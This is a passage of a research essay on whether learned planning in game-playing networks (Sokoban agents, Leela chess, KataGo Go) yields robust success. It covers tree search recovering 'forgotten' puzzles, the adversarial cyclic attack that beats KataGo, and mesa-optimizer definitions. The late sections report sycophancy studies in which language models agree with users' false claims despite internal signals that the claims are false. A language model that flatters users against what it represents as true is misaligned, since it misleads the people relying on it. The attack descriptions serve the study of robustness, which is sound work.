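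### How often look-ahead matters

A typical chess game contains few positions like the selected puzzles. Jenner notes that much of the network's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions, and that the mechanisms he and his colleagues found seem much less common in random positions. He calls this observation anecdotal. In reply to the critic, he said it was quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of the network's strength, but he didn't think the composed problems could rule out a larger share.

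He also told Filan that the network probably always looks ahead to some extent, because it seems hard for a network to switch a circuit off completely. In many positions, simpler rules would find the right move, so removing the look-ahead would not change the move. If so, playing strength depends more on how often look-ahead decides the move than on how often it occurs.

Researchers could get a more direct answer by testing the network in whole games. They could weaken the piece heads and L12H12 in every position, remove equally many heads elsewhere as a control, and compare how many rating points each version loses. They can't cut the links used in the puzzles, because in an ordinary position nobody knows in advance which future square's links to cut.

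## Whether added search removes the blunders in chess and Go

In the chess experiments so far, the Leela network played without the tree search it is normally paired with. If its blunders came only from too little planning, restoring the search should remove them. This is a cleaner test than giving the Sokoban network extra thinking time, which only let it continue its own learned computation.

With the logit lens, Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles whose correct move ranks first at an intermediate layer but not in the network's final output, usually because the last layers rank a safer move higher. They ran the complete engine on 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles and, for comparison, on puzzles that the network solves.

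### How the search chooses which move to examine

For every legal move *a* in a position *s*, the search stores three numbers. The prior *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the policy gives the move. *N*(*s*, *a*) counts how often the search has visited the move, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the average value of the positions it has evaluated below it. A position's value is the predicted probability of a win minus that of a loss, so it lies between −1 and 1. At each step down the tree, the search follows the move with the highest score

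*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)),

where the sum runs over all legal moves *b*, and *c* sets the weight of the second term. The first term favors moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus, proportional to the prior, that shrinks when the search visits the move and slowly grows while it visits others.

An unvisited move has no average yet, so the program has to assume one. According to the *Alphazero Primer* in the Leela project's documentation, AlphaZero assumes a draw (0), whereas Leela subtracts something from the value of the current position. Leela therefore rates an untried move a little below the position as a whole until the move's bonus makes up the difference.

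In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 5.8% and gives higher probabilities to three quiet moves that all lose.

| Move | Prior | Value after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Queen to c8 | 37.0% | −0.986 |
| Queen to d7 | 24.7% | −0.991 |
| Rook to d7 | 13.3% | −0.988 |
| Queen takes f1 (correct) | 5.8% | +0.998 |

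The value head scores the position immediately after the queen's capture as a win, but it evaluates that position only when the search visits it. Before the move, it scores Black's position at −0.946.

This simplified calculation uses the engine's default *c* of 1.745 and starts unvisited moves at −0.946 − 0.33 = −1.276, where 0.33 is the default reduction. The search first visits queen to c8, the move with the highest prior. That move then scores −0.986 + 1.745 · 0.370 · 1/2 = −0.663, while the correct move scores −1.276 + 1.745 · 0.058 · 1 = −1.175, so the search visits queen to c8 again.

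If the values in the table stay fixed, the three losing moves receive the first 28 visits, split 14, 9 and 5. By then the bonus of the correct move has grown to 1.745 · 0.058 · √28 ≈ 0.535, which raises its score to −0.741, just above the −0.758 of queen to c8. The 29th visit therefore goes to the correct move and reveals its value of +0.998, and all later visits go there too. The engine plays the move with the most visits, so the correct move needs 15 to overtake queen to c8's 14, for a total of 43. The engine would still lose this game with a search of 32 visits but would win it with 128. The real engine flattens the priors slightly and adjusts the starting values during the search, so its counts will differ.

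The number of visits before the search first examines a move grows steeply as the move's prior falls, because the bonus rises only with the square root of the total visits. If the correct move had a tenth of its prior, the search would make more than a thousand visits before examining it. The policy from the penultimate layer gives the correct move a probability of 30.6%, the highest of any move, so a search using that policy would examine it first.

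### What search recovers in chess

Sandmann and colleagues compared two versions of the engine that differ only in where the priors come from. One takes them from the final layer's policy, as Leela normally does, and the other from the penultimate layer's policy. Both use the same value head. The table shows how often each version played the correct first move for each limit on the number of positions it could examine. With one position, the engine plays the move with the highest policy probability.

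| Puzzles | Source of the priors | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | Final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten | Penultimate layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved | Final layer | 100.0% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Solved | Penultimate layer | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |

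The 0.0% and 100.0% in the first column follow from how the researchers sorted the puzzles. The engine recovers more than half of the forgotten puzzles by searching only eight positions, and nearly all of them by searching 2,048.

This recovery takes more search with the final layer's priors. The engine needs 32 positions to do about as well as it does with eight using the penultimate layer's priors. In forgotten puzzles, the correct move has a median prior of 15.9% at the final layer and 26.2% at the penultimate layer. With more search, the difference in performance nearly disappears, as the formula predicts.

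On the 23,601 solved puzzles, the final layer helps instead, but mostly without search. It leads by 23 percentage points with one position and by only about one point with eight. Across both sets, the final layer's priors solve more puzzles with one position (73% against 68%), while the penultimate layer's solve more with eight (92% against 88%). The combined set consists of selected tactical puzzles, so these results don't mean that Leela should discard its last layer. In whole games without search, the final layer's policy is about 600 rating points stronger.

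The selection also makes the 99.1% a limited guide to Leela's other mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues kept only puzzles in which the network gives each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%. The network therefore favors the correct continuation once the first move has been played, and search only has to reach that position. On average, the value head estimates the player's chance of winning at 21.6% before the correct first move and 75.6% after it.

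The exceptions are 71 forgotten puzzles that the normal engine never solves with 2,048 positions or fewer. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that Leela uses in training, which scores every untried first move as a win and therefore examines each at least once. It still failed to favor the correct move in 49 puzzles, although another engine, Stockfish, confirmed that the move wins in all of them. In most of these puzzles, the value head rates the position after the correct move as lost, so the search soon abandons that move.

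### Errors of preference and errors of evaluation

The two groups of puzzles contain different errors. In an error of preference, the policy gives a good move too little probability, but the value head correctly evaluates the position after the move. In an error of evaluation, the value head also evaluates that position incorrectly.

In the formula, the policy affects only the bonus, which shrinks as the search grows for any move that keeps a steady share of the visits. If a move receives a tenth of all visits, quadrupling the search roughly halves its bonus, so a wrong prior matters less over time. But the value enters through *Q*, and nothing in the formula reduces its weight. If the value head makes the same mistake in every position below a move, averaging a thousand of its predictions does not correct it.

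Search can still correct an evaluation error if it reaches positions that the value head judges correctly, or the end of the game, where the rules determine the score. The forgotten puzzles are an easy case because the evaluation usually improves after a single move. If the evaluation stays wrong for many moves, even a much larger search may not correct the error.

### A blind spot in Go

Go provides such a case. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighboring stones of the same color form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. To estimate who is winning, a program has to estimate which groups are safe from capture. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, combines a policy, a value head and a tree search in the same way as Leela, and also learned by playing against itself.

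Some attacks on such programs may exploit errors that search can correct. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for meaningless moves that, when added to a Go position, led a program to play an obviously bad move. Amateur players confirmed the mistake in 90% of the examples. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that the attack worked on KataGo at fewer than 50 visits per move, but that its estimate of the same positions hardly changed at 800 visits. This suggests that KataGo evaluates these positions well when it searches longer.

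Wang and colleagues also question how realistic the attack is, because the added moves include one by KataGo itself, and an attacker who can choose KataGo's moves could simply make it resign. Lan and colleagues therefore show that small changes to a position can mislead a program, but not that an opponent could create such positions.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that has to beat KataGo by ordinary play. It plays many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it searches, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first adversary got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games, but a simple rule against premature passing stopped it completely.

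The researchers then trained another adversary against KataGo with this rule in place. It lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in the shape of a ring, surrounds the group and captures it. This is called the cyclic attack. Against KataGo without the passing rule, the adversary won

- all 1,000 games when KataGo didn't search,
- 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move,
- 82% of 50 games at one million visits,
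- 72% of 50 games at ten million visits.

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search does seem to help, although the last two figures correspond to 41 and 36 wins, a difference that chance could explain. But KataGo still lost most of its games with more than 2,000 times as much search.

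The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and more visits didn't improve its results, so it doesn't win by calculating further than KataGo. It also isn't a strong player, since human amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from its games and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

For most of such a game, KataGo typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence. Often this confidence drops sharply only one move before the adversary captures the ring. A search in the middle of the game evaluates thousands of positions, but the ring still looks safe in nearly all of them.

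Suppose one move would save the ring and another would lose it twenty moves later, and the value head gives +0.98 after both and in every position along the way. Then *Q* is the same for both moves, and the search chooses between them by their priors, however many visits it makes. *Q* would differ only if the search followed the losing line all the way to the capture. It is unlikely to do so, because it also uses the value head to choose the opponent's moves, and the moves that surround the ring appear to gain the opponent nothing.

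Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the misjudgment by comparing positions that differ by a single stone, which completes or breaks the ring. KataGo's activations were similar up to layer 25 but differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26. Later training against the attack changed the same channels. These channels are probably involved in the error, but the researchers didn't edit them to see whether KataGo's judgment would change.

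### Three attempts at a defense

If the evaluation is at fault, training should help more than search. Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a cyclic attack is under way. The original adversary lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used only 32 visits. But after the researchers trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack.

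In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense on later networks and added two defenses of their own. For the first, they alternately trained KataGo and an adversary for nine rounds, so that KataGo faced each new variant of the attack. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network Leela uses.

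The second idea, which followed from a suggestion by KataGo's developer, was that a transformer might avoid the mistake because its attention heads reach the whole board. Convolutions work on small patches, so a convolutional network may have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that rule could fail on a large ring.

Every defense failed against a newly trained adversary. A KataGo network from May 2024 lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits, even though it had trained on positions from several earlier attacks. The network from the nine rounds lost 42% at the same budget to the last adversary of the series. The transformer lost 78%. It also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11. Convolutions therefore can't be the main cause, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently.

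The researchers report win rates at more than one search budget for some of these attacks. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, gives the lower figure for December 2023.

| Program under attack | Adversary's wins with less search | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any defense | 97.3% (4,096 visits) | 72% (10 million visits) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% (4,096 visits) | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
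| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% (4,096 visits) | 27% (65,536 visits) |
| KataGo after nine rounds, new adversary | 81% (512 visits) | 4% (4,096 visits) |

Search makes the attacks less successful in every row and nearly stops them in the last. The project's page *Iterated adversarial training* concludes that this version of KataGo is easy to attack until it searches a great deal. Training and search seem to work better together than separately. One explanation is that training corrects the evaluation of some ring positions, and a longer search is more likely to reach one of them before it is too late.

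These percentages depend on how much training the attacker received as well as on the defense. KataGo had more defensive training by December 2023 than in May, yet it lost more often at 4,096 visits, to an adversary that had also trained for longer. Training the new adversary in the last row took less than 5% of the computation used to train the network it attacked. It might do better at 4,096 visits with more training, but its progress had stalled, and training against an opponent that searches more takes a lot of computation.

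Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that needs no ring. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The adversary won 91% of games this way against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and it won less often as KataGo searched more. A commenter on the forum version of *Beyond the Board* suggested that this attack and the one in the last row of the table delay the collapse beyond what the network can foresee. The adversaries won less often at larger search budgets, which fits this idea, but nobody has measured how many moves before the collapse KataGo's evaluation becomes correct.

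With convolutions largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training the most likely remaining cause. They haven't tested this by training a program without self-play, but the mechanism is plausible. In self-play, both sides use the same value head. If it wrongly rates a ring as safe, the owner has little reason to defend it and the opponent has little reason to attack it. The ring then usually survives, and the result of the game reinforces the wrong evaluation. A larger search during training wouldn't necessarily correct this, because both sides would still use the same value head to choose which lines to follow.

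## How much internal planning contributes to robust success

KataGo examines thousands of positions before a move and still loses to an adversary that human amateurs can beat. Planning therefore doesn't guarantee success, whether a search program does it or a network has learned to do it. Concluding that a network will reliably reach an outcome because it plans requires further assumptions, and the failures in Sokoban, chess and Go show which of these are weak.

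### Five premises

In full, the inference needs all of the following:

1. The network represents a plan.
2. The plan drives what the network does.
3. The plan is correct in the situations that matter, and ready when the network has to act.
4. Nothing later in the network overrides the plan.
5. The plan aims at the outcome itself, and not at something that merely went with the outcome in training.

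Carla may have a route to the hospital and still not get there. She might ignore the route, her map might be out of date, or a passenger might grab the wheel. She might also be heading for a blue sign instead of the hospital, because every hospital she has visited so far had one outside.

The DRC provides the best evidence that a network represents a plan and acts on it, because editing its box channels changes its moves. For the Leela network, researchers have shown only that damaging the information about future moves hurts its play, not that inserting a different future move redirects its play. In the composed chess problems, it is doubtful whether the network represents a winning plan at all, since its value head mostly misses the win.

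Most of the Sokoban failures seem to come from plans that are wrong or late. On large zig-zag levels, the plan fades before it is complete. When the agent keeps pushing two boxes onto one target, the plan is impossible to carry out. A premature push often comes from a plan that would have been right a few ticks later. The agent solves one level after 16 thinking steps but fails it after 32, so the working plan has probably either faded or been replaced by a worse one. KataGo has a related problem because its search relies on a value head that rates a doomed ring of stones as safe.

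The premise that nothing overrides the plan does not hold for forgotten puzzles, because the last layers demote a correct move that an earlier layer ranked first. In some of these puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues also found signs of look-ahead with activation patching, so the network doesn't seem to fail them for lack of foresight. No comparable study of overrides exists for the DRC. Researchers could read its plan at every tick of a failed level and count how often a plan that would have worked appears and then disappears.

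Nobody has directly tested the last premise in either network. Such a test needs situations that separate the outcome from the features that usually accompany it, as with the blue doors in the maze example. The Sokoban agent earns points for each box as well as for finishing, so it might have learned to fill targets one at a time instead of trying to finish the level. Its premature pushes are consistent with this. But on 6.87% of medium levels, six thinking steps let the same network finish a level it would otherwise fail, which suggests that it plans too late more than that it has a different aim. The discount on future reward also makes the failures harder to interpret, because even an agent that pursued its reward perfectly would make some levels unsolvable to save time.

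In chess, the forgotten puzzles come closest to a test. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that generates Leela's training data on these puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. Training would have rewarded that move if such positions had come up, but they probably hadn't. In ordinary games, safe moves usually go with winning, so the network may have learned to favor them. In most of the puzzles, safety and winning call for different moves, and the network plays the safer one. An override can therefore also be a case of a network relying on something that usually accompanies success, so the last two premises aren't fully independent.

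If each of the last four premises held in 95% of situations, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 81% (0.95⁴). The network wouldn't necessarily fail in the remaining 19%, since it might still succeed through luck or a good rule of thumb. For the same reason, a high success rate doesn't show how much the plan contributed.

### What each measurement misses

Let *S* be a network's success rate, and *S*₀ the rate it would reach without planning but with its other abilities unchanged. Planning then contributes *S* − *S*₀. *S* is easy to measure, but *S*₀ belongs to a network that doesn't exist, so every method has to use a substitute for that network.

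One substitute is the same network with its plan removed. When Taufeeque and colleagues limited the memory of the path channels, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. On medium levels, where the intact network solves 76.6%, this would leave about 19% if the figure means percentage points, or 32% if it means a share of the original rate. Neither number is *S*₀. The rest of the network learned to work with these channels, so some of the loss is damage that a network trained without them wouldn't suffer, which makes planning look more important than it is. But the path channels can still compute a new short plan at every move, so the experiment removes only the stored plan, which makes planning look less important than it is. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

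In chess, researchers have removed much smaller parts of the network. Sandmann and colleagues selected forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the penultimate layer ranked the correct move first. When they removed a single attention entry in L12H12, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. The look-ahead may well have mattered in the other 70% too, since the network can pass on the information in other ways.

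Giving the network extra thinking time avoids this kind of damage, but it measures only what more planning adds to the planning already there. Six thinking steps raise the DRC's solve rate by 4.7 points, but we can infer little from that gain about how much the first few ticks contribute.

Taufeeque and colleagues also varied the penalty for taking time to think. They trained new networks for 800 million moves with a fifth action, standing still, which carried a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1 points, compared with 0.1 for a move. When the penalty was lower, the agents stood still more often, but mostly in place of walking in cycles. The total number of steps they spent on the two stayed about the same or fell slightly, and the agents solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels. If the benefit of more thinking had been much larger than the penalty, the total should have risen as the penalty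 fell. The agents therefore seem to take about as much thinking time as their reward makes worthwhile, but this doesn't show how they would do with none.

### A network without memory that also has a plan

The remaining method is to compare networks, ideally one that plans with one that doesn't. The ResNet looked like a good candidate for the network that doesn't plan, because it has no memory and so can't improve a plan from one move to the next. It has nine blocks of three convolutions each, so every board passes through 27 layers, compared with nine in the DRC's memory layers. Taufeeque and colleagues trained it on the same levels as the DRC, with the same settings and for the same two billion moves.

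But the ResNet also has a plan that can be read from its activations. A probe on them predicts the direction of future pushes with an F1 score of 84.5%, and is still about 80% accurate for moves 50 steps away. Probes on individual layers reach an F1 of at most 63.9%, in the early to middle layers, so different layers probably compute different parts of the plan.

The DRC's score of 86.4% is only slightly higher, but the two aren't directly comparable. The ResNet's probe was scored on medium levels and used 1,024 numbers per square, while the DRC's was scored on hard levels and used only 192. Both differences probably favor the ResNet, although the DRC's score excludes the first five steps, when its plan is least settled. More importantly, neither score measures whether the plans would solve the level.

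The paper's introduction mentions a causal plan in the ResNet, but the appendix reports only that a probe can read the plan from its activations. It doesn't report an edit to the plan that redirects a box, so we don't know whether the ResNet acts on the plan.

The networks' solve rates differ much more than their probe scores:

| Moves of training | ResNet, ordinary levels | DRC, ordinary levels | ResNet, medium levels | DRC, medium levels |
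|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 87.8% | 95.4% | 18.6% | 47.9% |
| 500 million | 93.1% | 97.9% | 39.7% | 66.6% |
| 1 billion | 95.4% | 99.2% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| 2 billion | 97.9% | 99.3% | 59.4% | 76.6% |

After two billion moves, the DRC leads by 17.2 points on medium levels. The choice of levels exaggerates this lead because the medium set favors networks with a memory, so the DRC's ability to keep and improve a plan doesn't explain all of it.

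The DRC's lead also shrinks if we compare the networks at equal skill instead of equal training. The ResNet after two billion moves and the DRC after 500 million both solve 97.9% of ordinary levels, and the DRC is ahead by only 7.2 points on medium levels. At an earlier stage, where both solve 95.4% of ordinary levels, the ResNet is ahead by 2.1 points on medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues observe that ResNets and DRCs with similar results on easy levels tend to perform similarly on harder ones. Much of the DRC's advantage may therefore come from learning faster.

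The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning, because both networks have a plan and they differ in memory, size and speed of learning. But it shows that a network can have a readable long-range plan and still fail four in ten medium levels.

A more informative experiment would correct the plan instead of removing it. On levels that the DRC fails, researchers could write the pushes from the published A* solution into the box channels while the agent plays. If the agent then solved the level, it had failed before because it lacked a correct plan. If it still failed, the problem would probably be in how the network turns its plan into moves.

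### Objections

Weak planning explains some of the Sokoban failures well. Stronger kernels let the agent solve larger zig-zag levels, and a DRC trained directly on medium levels solves 91.5% of them. Weak planning doesn't explain the forgotten puzzles, in which the network has already found the right move. More search recovered nearly all of those puzzles, but that search took place outside the network. In Go, the cyclic attack still won 72% of games when the defender used ten million visits per move. More planning can fix a plan that is incomplete or late, but it helps much less when the network misjudges where the plan leads.

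Many of the failures also occur in situations unlike those the networks trained on. That explains the failures, but it doesn't justify inferring robustness from planning, because a system that pursues an outcome robustly must also do so in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimizer to do better than a set of rules in those same situations. Planning does carry over to some of them. The DRC copes well with extra boxes because the same kernels work for any number of boxes, but it fails on larger boards because the kernels don't work over every distance. Whether planning helps in a new situation depends on which features of the situation the mechanism can handle, not simply on how new it is.

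An average success rate is a good guide to robustness only when single failures do little harm and nobody is looking for them. A rate of 99.3% on ordinary levels is probably robust enough for a puzzle game, but an agent that had to solve 100 randomly chosen levels of this kind in a row would manage it only 0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 50% of the time. An opponent can make failure far more common. KataGo was already stronger than the best human players when the cyclic attack beat it in 97.3% of games.

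A more fundamental objection is that success may come from many heuristics without any plan. Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues (2025), who found that neural networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. Much of the Leela network's strength may also come from heuristics, since look-ahead probably decides only some of its moves. The objection is weaker for the DRC, because editing its plan redirects the boxes. But even in the DRC, heuristics and planning are hard to separate, because each kernel is a local rule, such as extending a path by one square, and these rules together produce the plan.

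If heuristics can produce success, then a network's success isn't good evidence that it plans. Knowing that a network plans also isn't a good reason to expect it to succeed. For example, a driver who turns toward the hospital tower at every crossing may reach the hospital more reliably than one who plans a route with a bad map.

### Where the two definitions of an optimizer disagree

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal search, while Flint defines one by the outcome it tends to reach. The two definitions apply to the game-playing networks as follows.

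| System | Internal search for a represented objective | Tendency to reach the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DRC on boards of the training size | Partly: it selects between routes for a box, but no objective for the whole level is known | Yes on ordinary levels, unless a push makes the level unsolvable |
| DRC on zig-zag levels of 16 by 16 and above | The same | No |
| Leela network alone | Not shown: it looks ahead, but may not compare lines | Yes, against most human players |
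| KataGo with search, under the cyclic attack | Yes, though programmers supplied the search | No, in most games |

Taufeeque and colleagues call the DRC a learned optimizer, but whether it qualifies under the stricter reading in the table will remain unresolved until someone finds an objective for the level as a whole.

The definitions disagree most clearly about KataGo, which searches very thoroughly and can still be steered into a loss. The Leela network is the reverse case, because it usually beats weaker players but nobody has shown that it chooses moves by comparing outcomes. In forgotten puzzles, it evidently doesn't choose moves by its own estimate of winning. In 97.0% of these puzzles, its value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it plays.

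Multiplying the DRC's recurrent weights by 1.2 does not change how it plans, so its status under Hubinger and colleagues' definition stays the same. But the network can then solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25, so its basin of attraction in Flint's sense grows. Flint's definition is more directly useful for predicting whether a network will succeed. Hubinger and colleagues' definition helps explain why the basin ends where it does and how one might enlarge it.

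### Correct answers that language models lose

Researchers can apply the logit lens to language models too, and often find a correct answer in the middle layers that is missing from the output. In an early study, *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) showed models several worked examples with wrong answers before asking a question. Whether the examples were right or wrong made little difference in the early layers, but after a critical layer, accuracy with wrong examples fell from layer to layer. Attention heads in the late layers were copying the wrong answers, and removing these heads reduced the effect.

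*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses without misleading examples. Models with 2 to 9 billion parameters were asked how often a letter occurs in a word. The correct count was always one, two or three, and the models did little better than guessing. Yet linear probes could read the count from early and middle layers, and activation patching identified components in the last layers that lowered the probability of the correct answer. The paper concludes that the models often compute the answer and then suppress it.

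The suppression is well supported, but it is less certain that the models had already counted. In two of the three setups, the probe reads the activations on the word or its parts. If these activations encode the spelling, a linear probe could do the counting itself. Gemma and Qwen models also answered "1" most of the time, so the late layers may be biased toward a default answer, much as the Leela network's last layers usually favor a safer move in forgotten puzzles.

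A model can also fail because it can't express a correct answer it has found, even when nothing overrides that answer. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) had two models translate single words across 108 language pairs. The middle layers often contained the right concept in another language, most often English, but the last layers failed to turn it into the target language. This accounted for more than half of the failures in 65% of language pairs for one model and 78% for the other. These percentages may be too high, because the measure counts a correct word at any intermediate layer and in any language except the source.

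Studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, come closer to the forgotten puzzles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added a wrong opinion to multiple-choice questions, and seven models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. Llama-3.1-8B comes to prefer the user's answer at about layer 19, but with the opinion in the prompt, it doesn't strongly prefer the correct answer at any layer. The opinion seems to keep the correct answer from forming, so this is a weaker case of override than the title suggests.

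*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) reports stronger evidence from twelve models. A small set of attention heads carries a signal that a statement is false, both when the model judges the statement by itself and when a user asserts it. Silencing these heads in the small model Gemma-2-2B raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81% but barely changed the model's accuracy in judging facts. The signal therefore restrains agreement, but this result alone doesn't show that it was present in the 28% of cases where the model already agreed. The logit lens also showed a peak in the middle layers that shrank from an excess of 127% in Gemma-2-2B to 0% in Llama-3.1-70B, so late overrides may be less common, or harder to see, in larger models.

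In chess, the value head often correctly rates a line as winning when the policy gives it a low probability. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes a similar gap in language models. In some cases, a model ranked the correct answer to a factual question above every wrong candidate but didn't produce it once in 1,000 attempts. Leela's search eventually examines a neglected move because the move's bonus grows while the search visits other moves. Repeated sampling from a language model has no such bonus, so it may keep returning the same wrong answers.

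Some errors arise earlier in the network. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examines 73 sound clips for which a model answered correctly from the audio but wrongly from its own written caption. When the model used the caption, the wrong concept typically became dominant at about the depth where correct answers first appear, and the model never revised it. The paper also found that no single interior layer was indispensable, because the network compensated for whichever one the researchers deleted. Deleting a component can therefore make it look less important than it is, as with the single attention entry in chess.

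*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cautions that the logit lens assumes intermediate activations are already in the format the output stage expects, and that it reveals correlations, not causes. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives an example from models that reason in activations instead of words. The logit lens found what looked like intermediate results of a calculation even in models without the special training thought to produce them, and these readings didn't reliably track performance. The same caution applies to the plan read from the ResNet.

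These studies mostly concern single answers, whereas a plan has to work across many actions. Both require separate checks of whether a model contains the right answer, whether it uses that answer, and whether the answer reaches the output. Sandmann and colleagues consider it an open question whether overrides also affect mathematical reasoning. In mathematical reasoning, a model writes out many steps, so it may recover in a later step what it lost in an earlier one, but only if it has some chance of writing the right idea.
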